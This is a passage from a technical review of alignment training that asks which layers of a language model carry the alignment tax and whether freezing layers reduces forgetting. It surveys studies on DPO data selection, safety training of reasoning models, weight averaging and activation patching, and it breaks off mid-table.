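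*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) found that the two-step method also beat ordinary fine-tuning on transformer language models, again with smaller changes to the features. The models in that study were trained as classifiers, which need a new final layer. A language model entering preference training already has an output layer that fits its features, so the main cause of distortion in this theory is absent. The features could still change unevenly, because preference data activate only some of them.

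### Surgical fine-tuning

The best layers to train can depend on how the new data differs from the old. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one block of layers in an image network and froze the rest. When the new images were blurred or otherwise corrupted, training the first block worked best, with 82.8% accuracy compared with 79.9% for training the whole network. When the categories contained new kinds of object, such as different vegetables, training a middle block worked best. When the images stayed the same but every label changed to a different one, training the last layer gave 93.8% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for training the whole network.

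In a more controlled test, they damaged one part of a trained network with random noise and then retrained one part. The table shows the percent accuracy after retraining.

| Retrained part | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
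| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Everything | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining the damaged part always worked, and retraining a poorly chosen part could be disastrous. But retraining block 3 repaired damage to the last layer just as well as retraining the last layer did. So good results from training a particular layer don't prove that the property being changed is located in that layer.

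Preference training looks most like the changed-label case, which again would favour late layers. However, a fixed swap of labels requires no new judgment about the image, while a value such as honesty may require the model to notice features of a situation that it previously ignored. Lee and colleagues also used small training sets, and the advantage of the first block shrank as they added data. They measured accuracy only on the new images, so their results show that the network learned the new task better but not whether it retained more of its earlier abilities.

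Recent work on language models also finds that the important layers depend on the task. *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026) compared gradients in Mistral-7B for two related tasks, predicting why a writer would revise a text and generating the revision. Layers 21 to 30 were unimportant for generation, but layers 21, 22, 29 and 30 were important for prediction. In Llama3.1-8B, the two tasks relied on more similar sets of layers.

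Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether freezing layers reduces forgetting. Their model learned facts about 100,000 invented people, learned to answer questions about them, and then trained on 20,000 new people. Its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. But when they retrained it on half of the old questions, it answered about 96% of the other half correctly, so most of the knowledge was still there. The changes in its features seemed to start in the bottom layers and spread upward. Freezing the bottom layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, compared with 13% for elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and 77% for replaying a fifth of the old data. With each of these methods, the model learned the facts about the new people almost perfectly. In a separate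 test that required learning a series of new facts, however, freezing three layers throughout lowered success from 62% to 54%.

### What a study of layers has to control

A model with some layers frozen may forget less for reasons unrelated to which layers they are. A convincing study needs at least four controls:

1. **The number of trainable parameters.** Freezing half the layers halves this number, and a model with less room to learn may forget less because it learns less. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA cut forgetting from 19.9% to 0.6%, but average accuracy at the end was 59.5%, against 64.5% for full training. When LoRA learned as much as full training in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), it forgot about as much. Chen and colleagues' study of DPO, with its equal-sized adapters, is an example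 of this control.

2. **A learning rate tuned for each condition.** In Aguilar's image network, full training at a twentieth of the learning rate preserved 33% accuracy on the old task, while freezing 40% of the units preserved at most 19%. Only the 70% version beat it. Tuning for the new task alone isn't enough, because the rate that learns best may forget a great deal. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, LoRA seemed to forget less than full training when each method used only its best rate for learning, but this advantage disappeared across a range of rates.

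3. **The total distance moved from the starting model.** Equal training loss doesn't guarantee equal distance. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* trained four models of 1 billion parameters on assistant dialogues. At the same training loss, higher learning rates moved the models' features further from the originals and lowered their scores on general tests. A study should therefore report how far both weights and features moved.

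4. **A random choice of layers as a baseline.** Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B invented facts and tested it on older multiple-choice tasks. With attention frozen, accuracy on the worst of these was 36%. Also freezing a random 35% of the feed-forward weights raised it to 43%, and freezing the same number of carefully chosen weights raised it to 50%. Nearly half of the gain came from freezing that many weights at all. A study of layers needs the same comparison, with several random sets of equal size.

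A single run can't hold all of this constant, because a model with fewer trainable layers may have to change each layer more to learn the same thing. Researchers can instead train each set of layers at several learning rates and plot the ability lost against the new behaviour learned. The choice of layers matters if, for the same amount learned, training the chosen set causes less loss of ability than training either the full model or random sets with the same number of parameters.

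## How large is the alignment tax, and which layers carry it?

Measurements of the alignment tax range from nothing to almost 40 percentage points. The largest losses come from using SFT to teach reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. In recent tests on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, DPO caused average losses of about 1.5 to 5.5 points. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of which layers carry the tax. Its results suggest that the early layers do, but it changed layers after training instead of freezing them during training.

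### InstructGPT and the effect of size

Ouyang and colleagues reduced InstructGPT's capability losses by mixing pretraining data into the reinforcement learning. With each update toward higher reward, the model also trained on ordinary text of the kind GPT-3 had learned from. This is a form of replay, like mixing the penguin facts with the old ones. Replay reduced the losses on every test and raised one common-sense score above GPT-3's, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading comprehension tests. Replay also worked better than strengthening the KL penalty.

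Mixing alignment material into pretraining also has an alignment tax. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models trained this way scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven benchmarks, although a different order of training data may explain part of the drop.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the alignment tax depended on model size. RLHF lowered small models' scores on many tests. After RLHF, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher on questions asked without worked examples and about the same on questions with them.

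Model size doesn't reliably predict the alignment tax in newer models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared base models with the finished assistants built from them on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. Google's Gemma 3 gained 2 to 3 points at 1 and 4 billion parameters and lost about as much at 12 and 27 billion, the opposite of Anthropic's pattern. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 changed by less than a point at each of three sizes. These figures reflect all training between pretraining and release, including SFT, so they don't isolate the effect of preference training.

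Measuring only accuracy can also miss part of the loss. In all seven models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2–7 percentage points to 33–66. A model that answers as well as before but is nearly always certain is less useful, and most studies of the alignment tax wouldn't detect this.

### How much depends on the preference data

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used Anthropic's pairs of answers, one set comparing helpfulness and the other harmlessness. They measured ability as the average of five tests covering general knowledge, instruction following, science questions, coding and mathematics. They measured alignment as the share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the preferred answer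 the higher probability. The table shows the changes in percentage points after training on all the pairs, on a random 5%, and on the 5% their method selected.

| Model and data | Ability lost, all pairs | Ability lost, random 5% | Ability lost, selected 5% | Alignment gained, all pairs | Alignment gained, random 5% | Alignment gained, selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 3.76 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
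| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 8.67 | 7.00 | 10.82 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 3.33 | 1.92 | 3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 8.06 | 3.46 | 8.37 |

Training on a random 5% of the data instead of all of it removed between half and four fifths of the capability loss, probably because the model changed less. At the batch size used, the full data take about 1,000 updates and 5% takes about 50. The selected and random subsets are the same size, so the difference between their results must come from which pairs they contain.

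The losses also differed widely between abilities, which the averages don't show. After training on all the helpfulness pairs, Llama lost 10 points on instruction following and 9 on mathematics, but less than 3 on general knowledge.

Kim and colleagues' method avoids three kinds of preference pair. In the first, the starting model already strongly favours one answer. If that is the preferred answer, the model has little to learn, and if it is the rejected one, training has to change the model a lot. In the second, the answers differ greatly in length. DPO adds up log-probabilities over whole answers, so if the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, raising every token's log-probability by 0.05 widens the margin by 5 without teaching the model anything about quality. The third kind shares much of its vocabulary with tests of general ability.

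To check these ideas, the researchers divided the harmful and helpful data into fifths by each measure and trained a separate Llama model on each fifth. On the first measure, training on the lowest-risk fifth lowered ability by 0.08 points. Training on the highest-risk fifth lowered it by 3.48 points, and the model also learned less. For length, the corresponding losses were 0.38 and 2.19 points. Shared vocabulary had little effect on forgetting, but the model learned less than half as much from the fifth with the most overlap as from the fifth with the least.

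Training updated every layer in all of these models. If the preference pairs are well chosen, there may therefore be very little alignment tax left for freezing layers to remove, at least on these tests. The comparison is limited, because ranking fixed pairs correctly isn't the same as writing answers that people prefer.

Training only a few layers doesn't guarantee a small loss of capability either. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained adapters in 8 evenly spaced layers of Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32. The adapters amounted to 0.034% of the model's parameters. The training combined DPO with a term that kept the preferred answers probable. Over eight runs, accuracy fell by an average of 0.55 points on extracting details from financial filings, 3.5 points on writing tool calls and 30 points on sorting queries into five categories.

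About two thirds of Yuan's preference pairs favoured long analytical answers, while the sorting task required a single label. Yuan suggests that performance drops more on tasks whose format is further from the style that training rewards, but three tasks are too few to establish this. Yuan didn't train all 32 layers for comparison, so training only eight may still have prevented a larger loss.

Yuan also shows how scoring can create a false alignment tax. Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to fall to 62% because the model had changed how it wrote section names and the scorer required an exact match. When the scorer treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer, accuracy was 99%.

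### Safety training of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can badly damage this ability. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained all the weights of s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples of harmful requests. One dataset paired each request with a similar short thought and an immediate refusal, and the other contained long reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the short refusals, then tried having that model restate the examples in its own words before training on them. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers. The studies used different tests, so only the change within each row of the table is meaningful.

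| Study and model | Safety training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, s1.1-32B | SFT, short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang, s1.1-32B | SFT, long reasoning | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie, s1.1-7B | SFT, short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie, s1.1-7B | SFT, restated refusals | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 65.5 | 62.1 |
| Sun, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 73.4 | 72.2 |

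Safety training on short refusals reduced the larger s1.1 model's score to below the 40.8 it had before it learned to reason at length. It also cut harmful answers from 60% to 1%, whereas training on long reasoning left them at 31%. Huang and colleagues didn't test how much of the drop in score came only from the model learning to reason more briefly.

Restating the examples recovered most of the loss and lowered the average safety score only from 99.5% to 96.3%. Xie and colleagues found that reasoning declined more when training moved the model's outputs further from their original distribution. They also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already recognise harmful requests. If so, most of the damage in the first experiment was unnecessary, whichever layers it affected.

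Reinforcement learning for safety reduced capabilities much less. Sun and colleagues tested two standard algorithms on three model sizes and measured losses of about 1 to 4 points in average score across five tests. With their own method, which removes the part of each safety update that conflicts with reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points and the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models gained slightly. Differences this small are hard to interpret because one of the tests has only 30 problems, and a single extra correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points.

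How well limiting the change preserves an ability also depends on the ability. The refusal adapters in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* preserved reasoning and worked even at rank 1, the smallest possible. But the same approach did not work well for preserving ordinary instruction following. The proposed explanation is that reasoning uses many independent directions in the weights, so a small unneeded change disturbs only a small fraction of them.

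### Averaging the weights from before and after

Lin and colleagues looked for the best way to reduce the tax in the 26-layer OpenLLaMA-3B. They first trained it with SFT and measured all later losses against that version. For the preference stage, they mainly used rejection sampling. In each round, they sampled 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one a reward model scored highest, and trained the model on the answers they kept. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation steadily declined, while common sense improved at first and then declined.

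They tried stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, LoRA, and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. Each reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. The best trade-off overall came from model averaging, which requires no further training. If θ₀ stands for the weights before preference training and θ for the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

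where α is between 0 and 1. Averaging also beat a stronger KL penalty. It beat replay of pretraining data on common sense and translation, but replay did better on reading comprehension. Even their largest replay set covered well under 1% of the pretraining data, so it may have missed material that some abilities depend on.

Later results support averaging in larger models. For Gemma 3 at 12 and 27 billion parameters, the best averages of the base and finished versions scored more than 4 points higher on MMLU-Pro than the finished versions. Hu and colleagues found that these averages also recovered much of the lost calibration. However, toxic output increased as the average moved toward the base model.

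### Averaging one part at a time

To test whether depth matters, Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's layers into an early part (1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and a late part (18 to 26). They averaged one part's weights with their values from before preference training and left the other two parts unchanged. Each part gave a different trade-off between reward and scores on the language tests. Averaging the early part improved both over some range of averaging ratios, and it had the same benefit in models trained with DPO and PPO.

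This suggests that some of what preference training did to the early layers harmed old abilities without helping the new behaviour. Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the benefit comes from combining two sets of features. Suppose the old and new models each rely on n features, n₀ of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p. Averaging helps more when the two tasks are similar than when they are unrelated, and the difference is

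F(√2 · (1 − p) · n / √(n + n₀)) − F((1 − p) · √n)

where F is a function that rises from 0 to 1. If the models share no features, the number inside the first F is 1.41 times the number inside the second. If they share all of them, the two are equal and the advantage disappears. Two models that solve similar tasks in different ways are unlikely to fail together, so their average is more reliable than either.

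Lin and colleagues then argue that tasks have the most in common in the early layers, because better representations of words help with both translation and polite conversation. This step is an analogy, since their proof concerns a simple classifier with one layer of features, and they didn't measure how much the two models' features overlap at each depth.

Their practical method, heterogeneous model averaging, gives each part its own ratio. With K parts, part k of the final model is

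αₖ · θₖ + (1 − αₖ) · θ₀ₖ

where θₖ and θ₀ₖ are that part's weights after and before preference training. The ratios must have a chosen mean α. If that is 0.4, for instance, three parts could have ratios of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. Within this limit, the method picks the ratios that make a set of about 2,000 high-reward answers most probable. It needs no data from the abilities it is meant to protect.

Dividing the model into three parts, each with its own ratio, gave a better trade-off than a single ratio under all three training methods. Six or nine parts did slightly worse than three, probably because the ratios began to overfit the reward. When Lin and colleagues instead chose 26 ratios, one per layer, to suit reading comprehension, performance on common sense hardly improved. The best ratios for one ability may therefore be poor for another.

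They also applied the method to two finished 7-billion-parameter assistants. GPT-4 judged how often the assistants' answers to the AlpacaEval test prompts beat its own.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged by part | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
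| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged by part | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score improved, but most of the gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the larger increase in win rate is about ten more wins. The GPT-4 comparison doesn't include a version averaged with a single ratio, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using different ratios for different parts. Lin and colleagues say their method reduces the tax significantly but doesn't eliminate it.

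### Restoring a layer is not freezing it

Restoring the early layers' old weights after training doesn't show whether developers should freeze those layers. When a layer is free to change during training, the other layers adapt to its changes, and they keep those adaptations when someone later restores its old weights. If the layer is frozen from the start, the other layers adapt to its original weights instead.

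The toy network from the previous section shows the difference. In that network, w₁ feeds both outputs and b feeds only the value output. The aim is again to raise only the value output, from 1 to 1.5.

| Procedure | w₁ | b | Ability output | Value output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train both | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.5 |
| Train both, then restore w₁ | 1 | 1.22 | 1 | 1.22 |
| Freeze w₁, train b | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
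| Train both, then restore b | 1.22 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Freeze b, train w₁ | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Restoring w₁ after training repairs the ability but undoes more than half of the change in the value output. Freezing w₁ keeps both the ability and the value change, because b makes up the difference during training. Freezing b harms the ability more than restoring it does, raising the ability output to 1.5 rather than leaving it at 1.22. Testing layers by restoring them after training can therefore make freezing look either worse or better than it is.

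Lin and colleagues theorize that averaging helps because it mixes old and new features in the early layers. Frozen early layers would contain only the old features, so freezing them could prevent some forgetting without reproducing the gain in reward.

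## Where in the network do the changes made by alignment training sit?

Lin and colleagues restored old weights one part at a time and got the best results from the early layers. Other researchers compared models before and after alignment training, without freezing or restoring any layer. One study found the differences mainly in the middle layers, another in the last ten, and a third found them spread almost evenly across the network. The studies measured different things, so their results mostly don't contradict each other.

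### Four measurements of one network

Suppose a network has three layers, and each multiplies its input by a single weight. The network's input is 1, and its output is the margin by which it scores a good answer above a bad one. Training changes the first two weights and raises the margin from 2 to 3.75.

| Layer | Weight, before and after | Signal, before and after | Margin gained from new weight alone | Margin gained from new signal |
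|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 2.5 | 1, 1.875 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 3.75 | 0 | 1.75 |

The signal is the number each layer outputs. The fourth column shows the effect of putting one trained weight into the untrained network. The fifth shows the effect of copying the trained network's signal into the untrained network after a given layer, then running the remaining untrained layers on it.

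Layer 2 has the largest change in weight. Training did not change layer 3's weight, but layer 3 has the largest change in signal because it doubles the change it receives from layer 2. Layer 1's new weight contributes the most to the margin. Copying the signal works best from layer 2 onward, where the signal contains the effects of both new weights.

None of these measurements shows which layers had to change. Raising only the last weight from 2 to 3.75 would have produced the same margin.

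### How many weights change, and where

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared model weights before and after a stage of training. It counted a weight as unchanged if its two stored values differed by no more than 0.00001.

| Training | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on familiar data | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% |
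| DPO on familiar data | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | Mistral 7B | 80.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without SFT | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| SFT on the model's own best answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.2% |
| SFT on other answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% |
| DPO on unfamiliar data | Zephyr-7B-β | 7.7% |

In the first five rows, the models trained on text close to what they would have written, either because they generated the answers themselves or because SFT had already taught them to write similar ones. Mukherjee and colleagues consider this the main reason so few weights changed. The KL penalty made almost no difference. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, 69.8% of weights stayed the same with it and 68.8% without it.

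In one model trained with DPO and another trained with reinforcement learning, nearly every layer and every weight matrix had a similar share of the changed weights. Only the normalization weights, which rescale the vectors inside each layer, hardly changed. Mukherjee and colleagues infer that recovering the fully trained model's behaviour requires updating all layers. But the even spread shows only that training used all the layers when it was free to, and other changes in fewer layers might produce similar behaviour. The count also doesn't measure how far each weight moved. SFT on OLMo2, for instance, moved the weights in late layers furthest.

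A second experiment repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed in the first run. With DPO, 94% of all weights ended at the same values as in the first run, and the average score on five reasoning tests was 41.9, compared with 40.3 after full training. Freezing the other weights did no harm, but choosing which ones to freeze required a complete training run first. The weights that change in one run at least partly predict those that change in another. Two DPO runs with different random seeds had about 60% of their changed weights in common, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

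Some of the unchanged weights may have received updates too small to alter their stored values. These models use bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update must be at least about half that size to change the stored weight. The finished models do contain few altered weights, but this doesn't prove that training acted on only a small part of the network.

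*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern in DPO. If the preferred and rejected answers begin with the same words, those words contribute the same gradient to both log-probabilities. DPO subtracts one log-probability from the other, so the contributions cancel. The theory also predicts that a small subset of the preference pairs determines the final update. It assumes a simplified model of training in which outputs depend linearly on the weights. Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because SFT on a model's own answers also changed few weights, and SFT has no rejected answer to subtract.

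### Which layers the preference pairs push on

A gradient shows how strongly a training example would change each weight at a given point in training. *Layer-wise Gradient Disentanglement* (ICML 2026) used gradients to separate two kinds of difficulty in DPO. Prompts with complex meaning mainly drove updates in the lower layers, while uncertainty about which answer was better affected the upper layers.

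Li, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *What Do LLMs Learn First?*, tested nearly the same idea on the 32-layer Zephyr-7B-SFT. They called a prompt complex if the model's sampled answers varied widely in how predictable they were to another language model. This measure correlated with human ratings of difficulty at 0.58. They called a preference ambiguous if a judge model gave the two answers similar scores. The table shows the share of the gradient in the first 16 layers.

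| Prompt | Clear preference | Ambiguous preference |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Complex | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Prompt complexity accounted for 72% of the variation in this share, and preference ambiguity for only 8%. Ambiguity moved the gradient toward the late layers only when the prompt was simple. The link between complex prompts and early layers is therefore much better supported than the link between ambiguous preferences and late layers.

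Even the first link depends on how one reads the numbers. Li and colleagues' formula divides the length of the early layers' gradient by the length of the whole gradient. The squares of the early and late lengths add up to the square of the whole length, so an early value of 0.68 would imply a late value of 0.73, but their chart shows 0.32. If the formula is right, the late half received the larger gradient even for complex prompts.

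A large gradient also doesn't guarantee a large change in the weights. Gradients from different examples can cancel, and common optimizers such as Adam scale each weight's step by the usual size of its gradient, which evens out differences between layers. The results suggest that freezing the early half of a model might make complex prompts harder to learn from, but neither study tested this by freezing layers. *Layer-wise Gradient Disentanglement* adjusted the pace of training separately for the two kinds of difficulty and beat ordinary DPO by 4.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0. That result is stronger evidence for the training schedule than for any claim about where the changes sit.

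### Which internal signals change

In *SPINAL*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured what passes through each layer rather than the layer's weights. They compared base and DPO-trained versions of models from five families, including Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 3, and concluded that DPO mostly recalibrates layers 21 to 30 and largely preserves the earlier ones.

One of their two measures tracks how predictions develop with depth. It uses the "logit lens", which applies the model's output matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. This gives a provisional next-token prediction for each layer. The distance between the predictions p and q of neighbouring layers is

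2 · arccos( Σ √(p(y) · q(y)) )

where the sum runs over possible next tokens y. The distance is zero for identical predictions and at most π, or 3.14. If one layer gives two tokens 50% each and the next gives them 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.64. In the trained models, predictions moved less from layer to layer near the end of the network.

The other measure, α, describes how a layer's activity is distributed over different directions. Das and colleagues rank the directions by strength and fit a curve in which the strength of direction k is proportional to k^(−1/α). They found that training raised α in the late layers, which they interpret as activity concentrating in fewer directions. But in their formula, a higher α means that strength falls more slowly, so the activity is more spread out. The tenth direction is a tenth as strong as the first at α = 1, and about a third as strong at α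 = 2. Their abstract defines α as the reciprocal of the α in this formula, so it isn't clear whether training concentrated the activity or spread it out.

The evidence that the changes sit in late layers is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The main score adds up changes over only the last ten layers, which were chosen in advance, so a high score can't show that earlier layers changed less. The reported scores also don't match the published formula, which gives 0.44 for Phi-2 instead of 0.779. In Llama 3.2 3B, which was measured at all depths, α did change most in late layers, but the comparison was between the base model and the finished assistant, so it includes the effects of SFT. During DPO, the last ten layers received 56% to 64% of the squared gradient, whereas an even spread over 30 layers would give them a third.

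Replacing Phi-2's layers 21 to 30 with random weights lowered its score to 0.312. The score would probably have dropped whichever layers DPO had changed, since scrambling the last layers disrupts any measurement taken there. Das and colleagues describe their finding as a correlation and don't claim that the late layers cause aligned behaviour. Signals in the late layers also include the effects of every earlier change, as in layer 3 of the toy network.

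Another way of measuring points to different layers. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six preference-training methods, using adapters on the attention matrices. For each layer, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the layer's activity which of two answers an AI judge had preferred. The probes worked best in the early-middle or middle-late layers.

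A probe shows where information is easy to read, which may not be where training put it. The models had already been instruction-tuned, so some of the preference information was there before the new training. How easily probes can read preferences also doesn't closely track behaviour. In Llama-3.2-3B, DPO made preferred answers harder for probes to distinguish, while KTO, which learns from answers individually labelled good or bad, made them easier to distinguish. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, rose from 6.33 to 6.45 with DPO and fell to 6.31 with KTO. Those differences are small enough to be noise, but they are not evidence that a clearer internal signal produces better answers.

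### Copying activity from one model into another

Activation patching goes further than a probe, because it changes the network's activity and measures the effect on its answers. *Alignment is Localized* applied it to the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using 80 of Anthropic's preference pairs. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run both models on the same prompt and answer, and save the vectors at every layer.
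2. Run the base model again, but replace its vectors at one layer with those from the tuned model.
3. Let the base model's remaining layers finish, and measure how much more it now favours the preferred answer over the rejected one.

Patching the middle layers had the largest effect, while patching early or late layers did little. Two controls, patching in random noise and patching in the base model's own vectors, had almost no effect. *Hierarchical Alignment* cites a similar result from a 2025 study of steering, which means altering a model's activity as it runs. Steering the middle layers was often more effective than steering the final one.

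Patching can show that a signal is enough to change the answers, but not which layers created it. The vectors at layer 8 contain the effects of every weight that training changed up to that layer. The last column of the toy table measures the same thing, and the effect there never shrinks with depth. If the patch replaced the vectors of all tokens, patching the final layer should have made the base model behave almost exactly like the tuned one, so the weak effect of late layers is puzzling. Perhaps the patch covered only some tokens, or the tuned model favoured the preferred answers only slightly more than the base model did.

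In the reverse experiment, copying the base model's vectors into the tuned model hardly changed which answers it favoured, so the middle layers look less essential. *Alignment is Localized* interprets this as a one-way flow of alignment information. It could also mean that the tuned model's later layers can produce the preferred behaviour even from the base model's middle-layer signals. In that case, the middle layers would be sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, and training other layers might work as well.

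The same study used LASSO regression to look for the few layers where the distance between the two models' activity best predicts the effect of patching. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), so larger differences at that layer went with smaller gains. This result is hard to interpret. Activity in neighbouring layers is usually similar, and with only 80 pairs, LASSO may pick one of several similar layers almost arbitrarily.

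The study also kept only the four strongest directions of the tuned model's activity at layer 9 before copying it. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activity, which suggests that very few directions are needed. But the paper gives these directions' share of the variation as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. If the higher figure is right, the simplified activity was nearly the same as the original, so the similar effect is much less surprising. Tests of *PALC*, a method that adjusts a model's output scores without retraining it, also suggest that human preferences occupy few dimensions.

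This result is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that weight updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Rank counts every independent direction in which a matrix changed, however slightly. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters one weight in 4,096 but still gives a full-rank update. Most directions in such an update could have little influence on which answer the model prefers.

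The patching study covers one small model, and the two versions of that model differ by more than preference training. The study's text describes the tuned version as trained with SFT, but its figures label it as DPO. The middle-layer signal could therefore partly reflect learning to follow instructions or write like an assistant. Two more direct tests are removing individual layers' adapters after DPO and freezing some layers from the start to see whether the others can still learn the preferences.

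## Does supervised fine-tuning forget less when some layers are frozen?

Freezing part of a model during SFT has reduced forgetting in several experiments, sometimes without reducing new learning. But the studies differ on which layers are best to freeze, and in some of them ordinary SFT caused little forgetting.

Unlike preference training, SFT never compares a better answer with a worse one, and it can change a model much more. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on answers unlike a model's own changed far more weights than DPO on familiar data did. SFT experiments may therefore overstate how much forgetting preference training causes, and so how much freezing layers could prevent.

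### A mask over weight changes

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, looked for the parts of a model that SFT doesn't need to change. They use "layer" to mean a single weight matrix, so Llama 2-7B has 225 layers: seven in each of its 32 blocks, plus an output matrix. Their method can freeze one matrix in a block and train the other six, so its results are only indirectly about depth.

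The method, called ILA, starts with ordinary SFT. Once the loss is stable, it gives each matrix a score sᵢ and sets the matrix to

θᵢ = θ₀ᵢ + σ(sᵢ) · Δθᵢ

where θ₀ᵢ is the matrix before SFT, Δθᵢ is the change that SFT made, and σ is the logistic function. A high score keeps nearly all of the change and a very negative one removes it. Gradient descent then adjusts only the scores to lower the SFT loss, which took 11 minutes. The matrices whose changes help most with the new data get the highest scores. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the original model with the lowest-scoring quarter of its matrices frozen.

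The scoring doesn't measure old abilities. It is also based on removing each change after training, which can give a different result from freezing, as the toy network in the section on the alignment tax showed. Only the run with frozen matrices tests freezing directly.

Shi and colleagues scored the matrices separately on three sets of example answers and called the top 75% in each case important. For any two datasets, the important sets had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.90, which means that about 90% of the matrices in at least one set were in both. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance. If two sets each contain a random 75% of the matrices, a given matrix has a 0.75², or 0.5625, chance of being in both and a 1 − 0.25², or 0.9375, chance of being in at least one. The expected similarity is therefore about 0.5625/0.9375, or 0.6.

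The agreement is still far above chance. Of the roughly 56 matrices that were unimportant on one dataset, about 47 were also unimportant on another, compared with 14 for random choices. Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B shared about 26 unimportant matrices, with a similarity of about 0.70. The ranking also depends on the method's settings. Changing the starting value of the scores from 4 to 1 altered the selection more than changing the dataset did, giving a similarity of 0.78. Shi and colleagues argue that the stable rankings support the view that alignment data mostly teach style.

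### What freezing the least important quarter did

Shi and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B with LoRA on 10,000 human-written examples. Freezing the least important quarter of the matrices raised the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 44.58 to 45.78, and its MT-Bench score from 4.02 to 4.33. They also compared other ways of choosing the same number of matrices to freeze. The table includes results on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and Vicuna, a set of single-turn chat prompts. GPT-4o scored the answers on MT-Bench and Vicuna.

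| Frozen matrices | MMLU | HellaSwag | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
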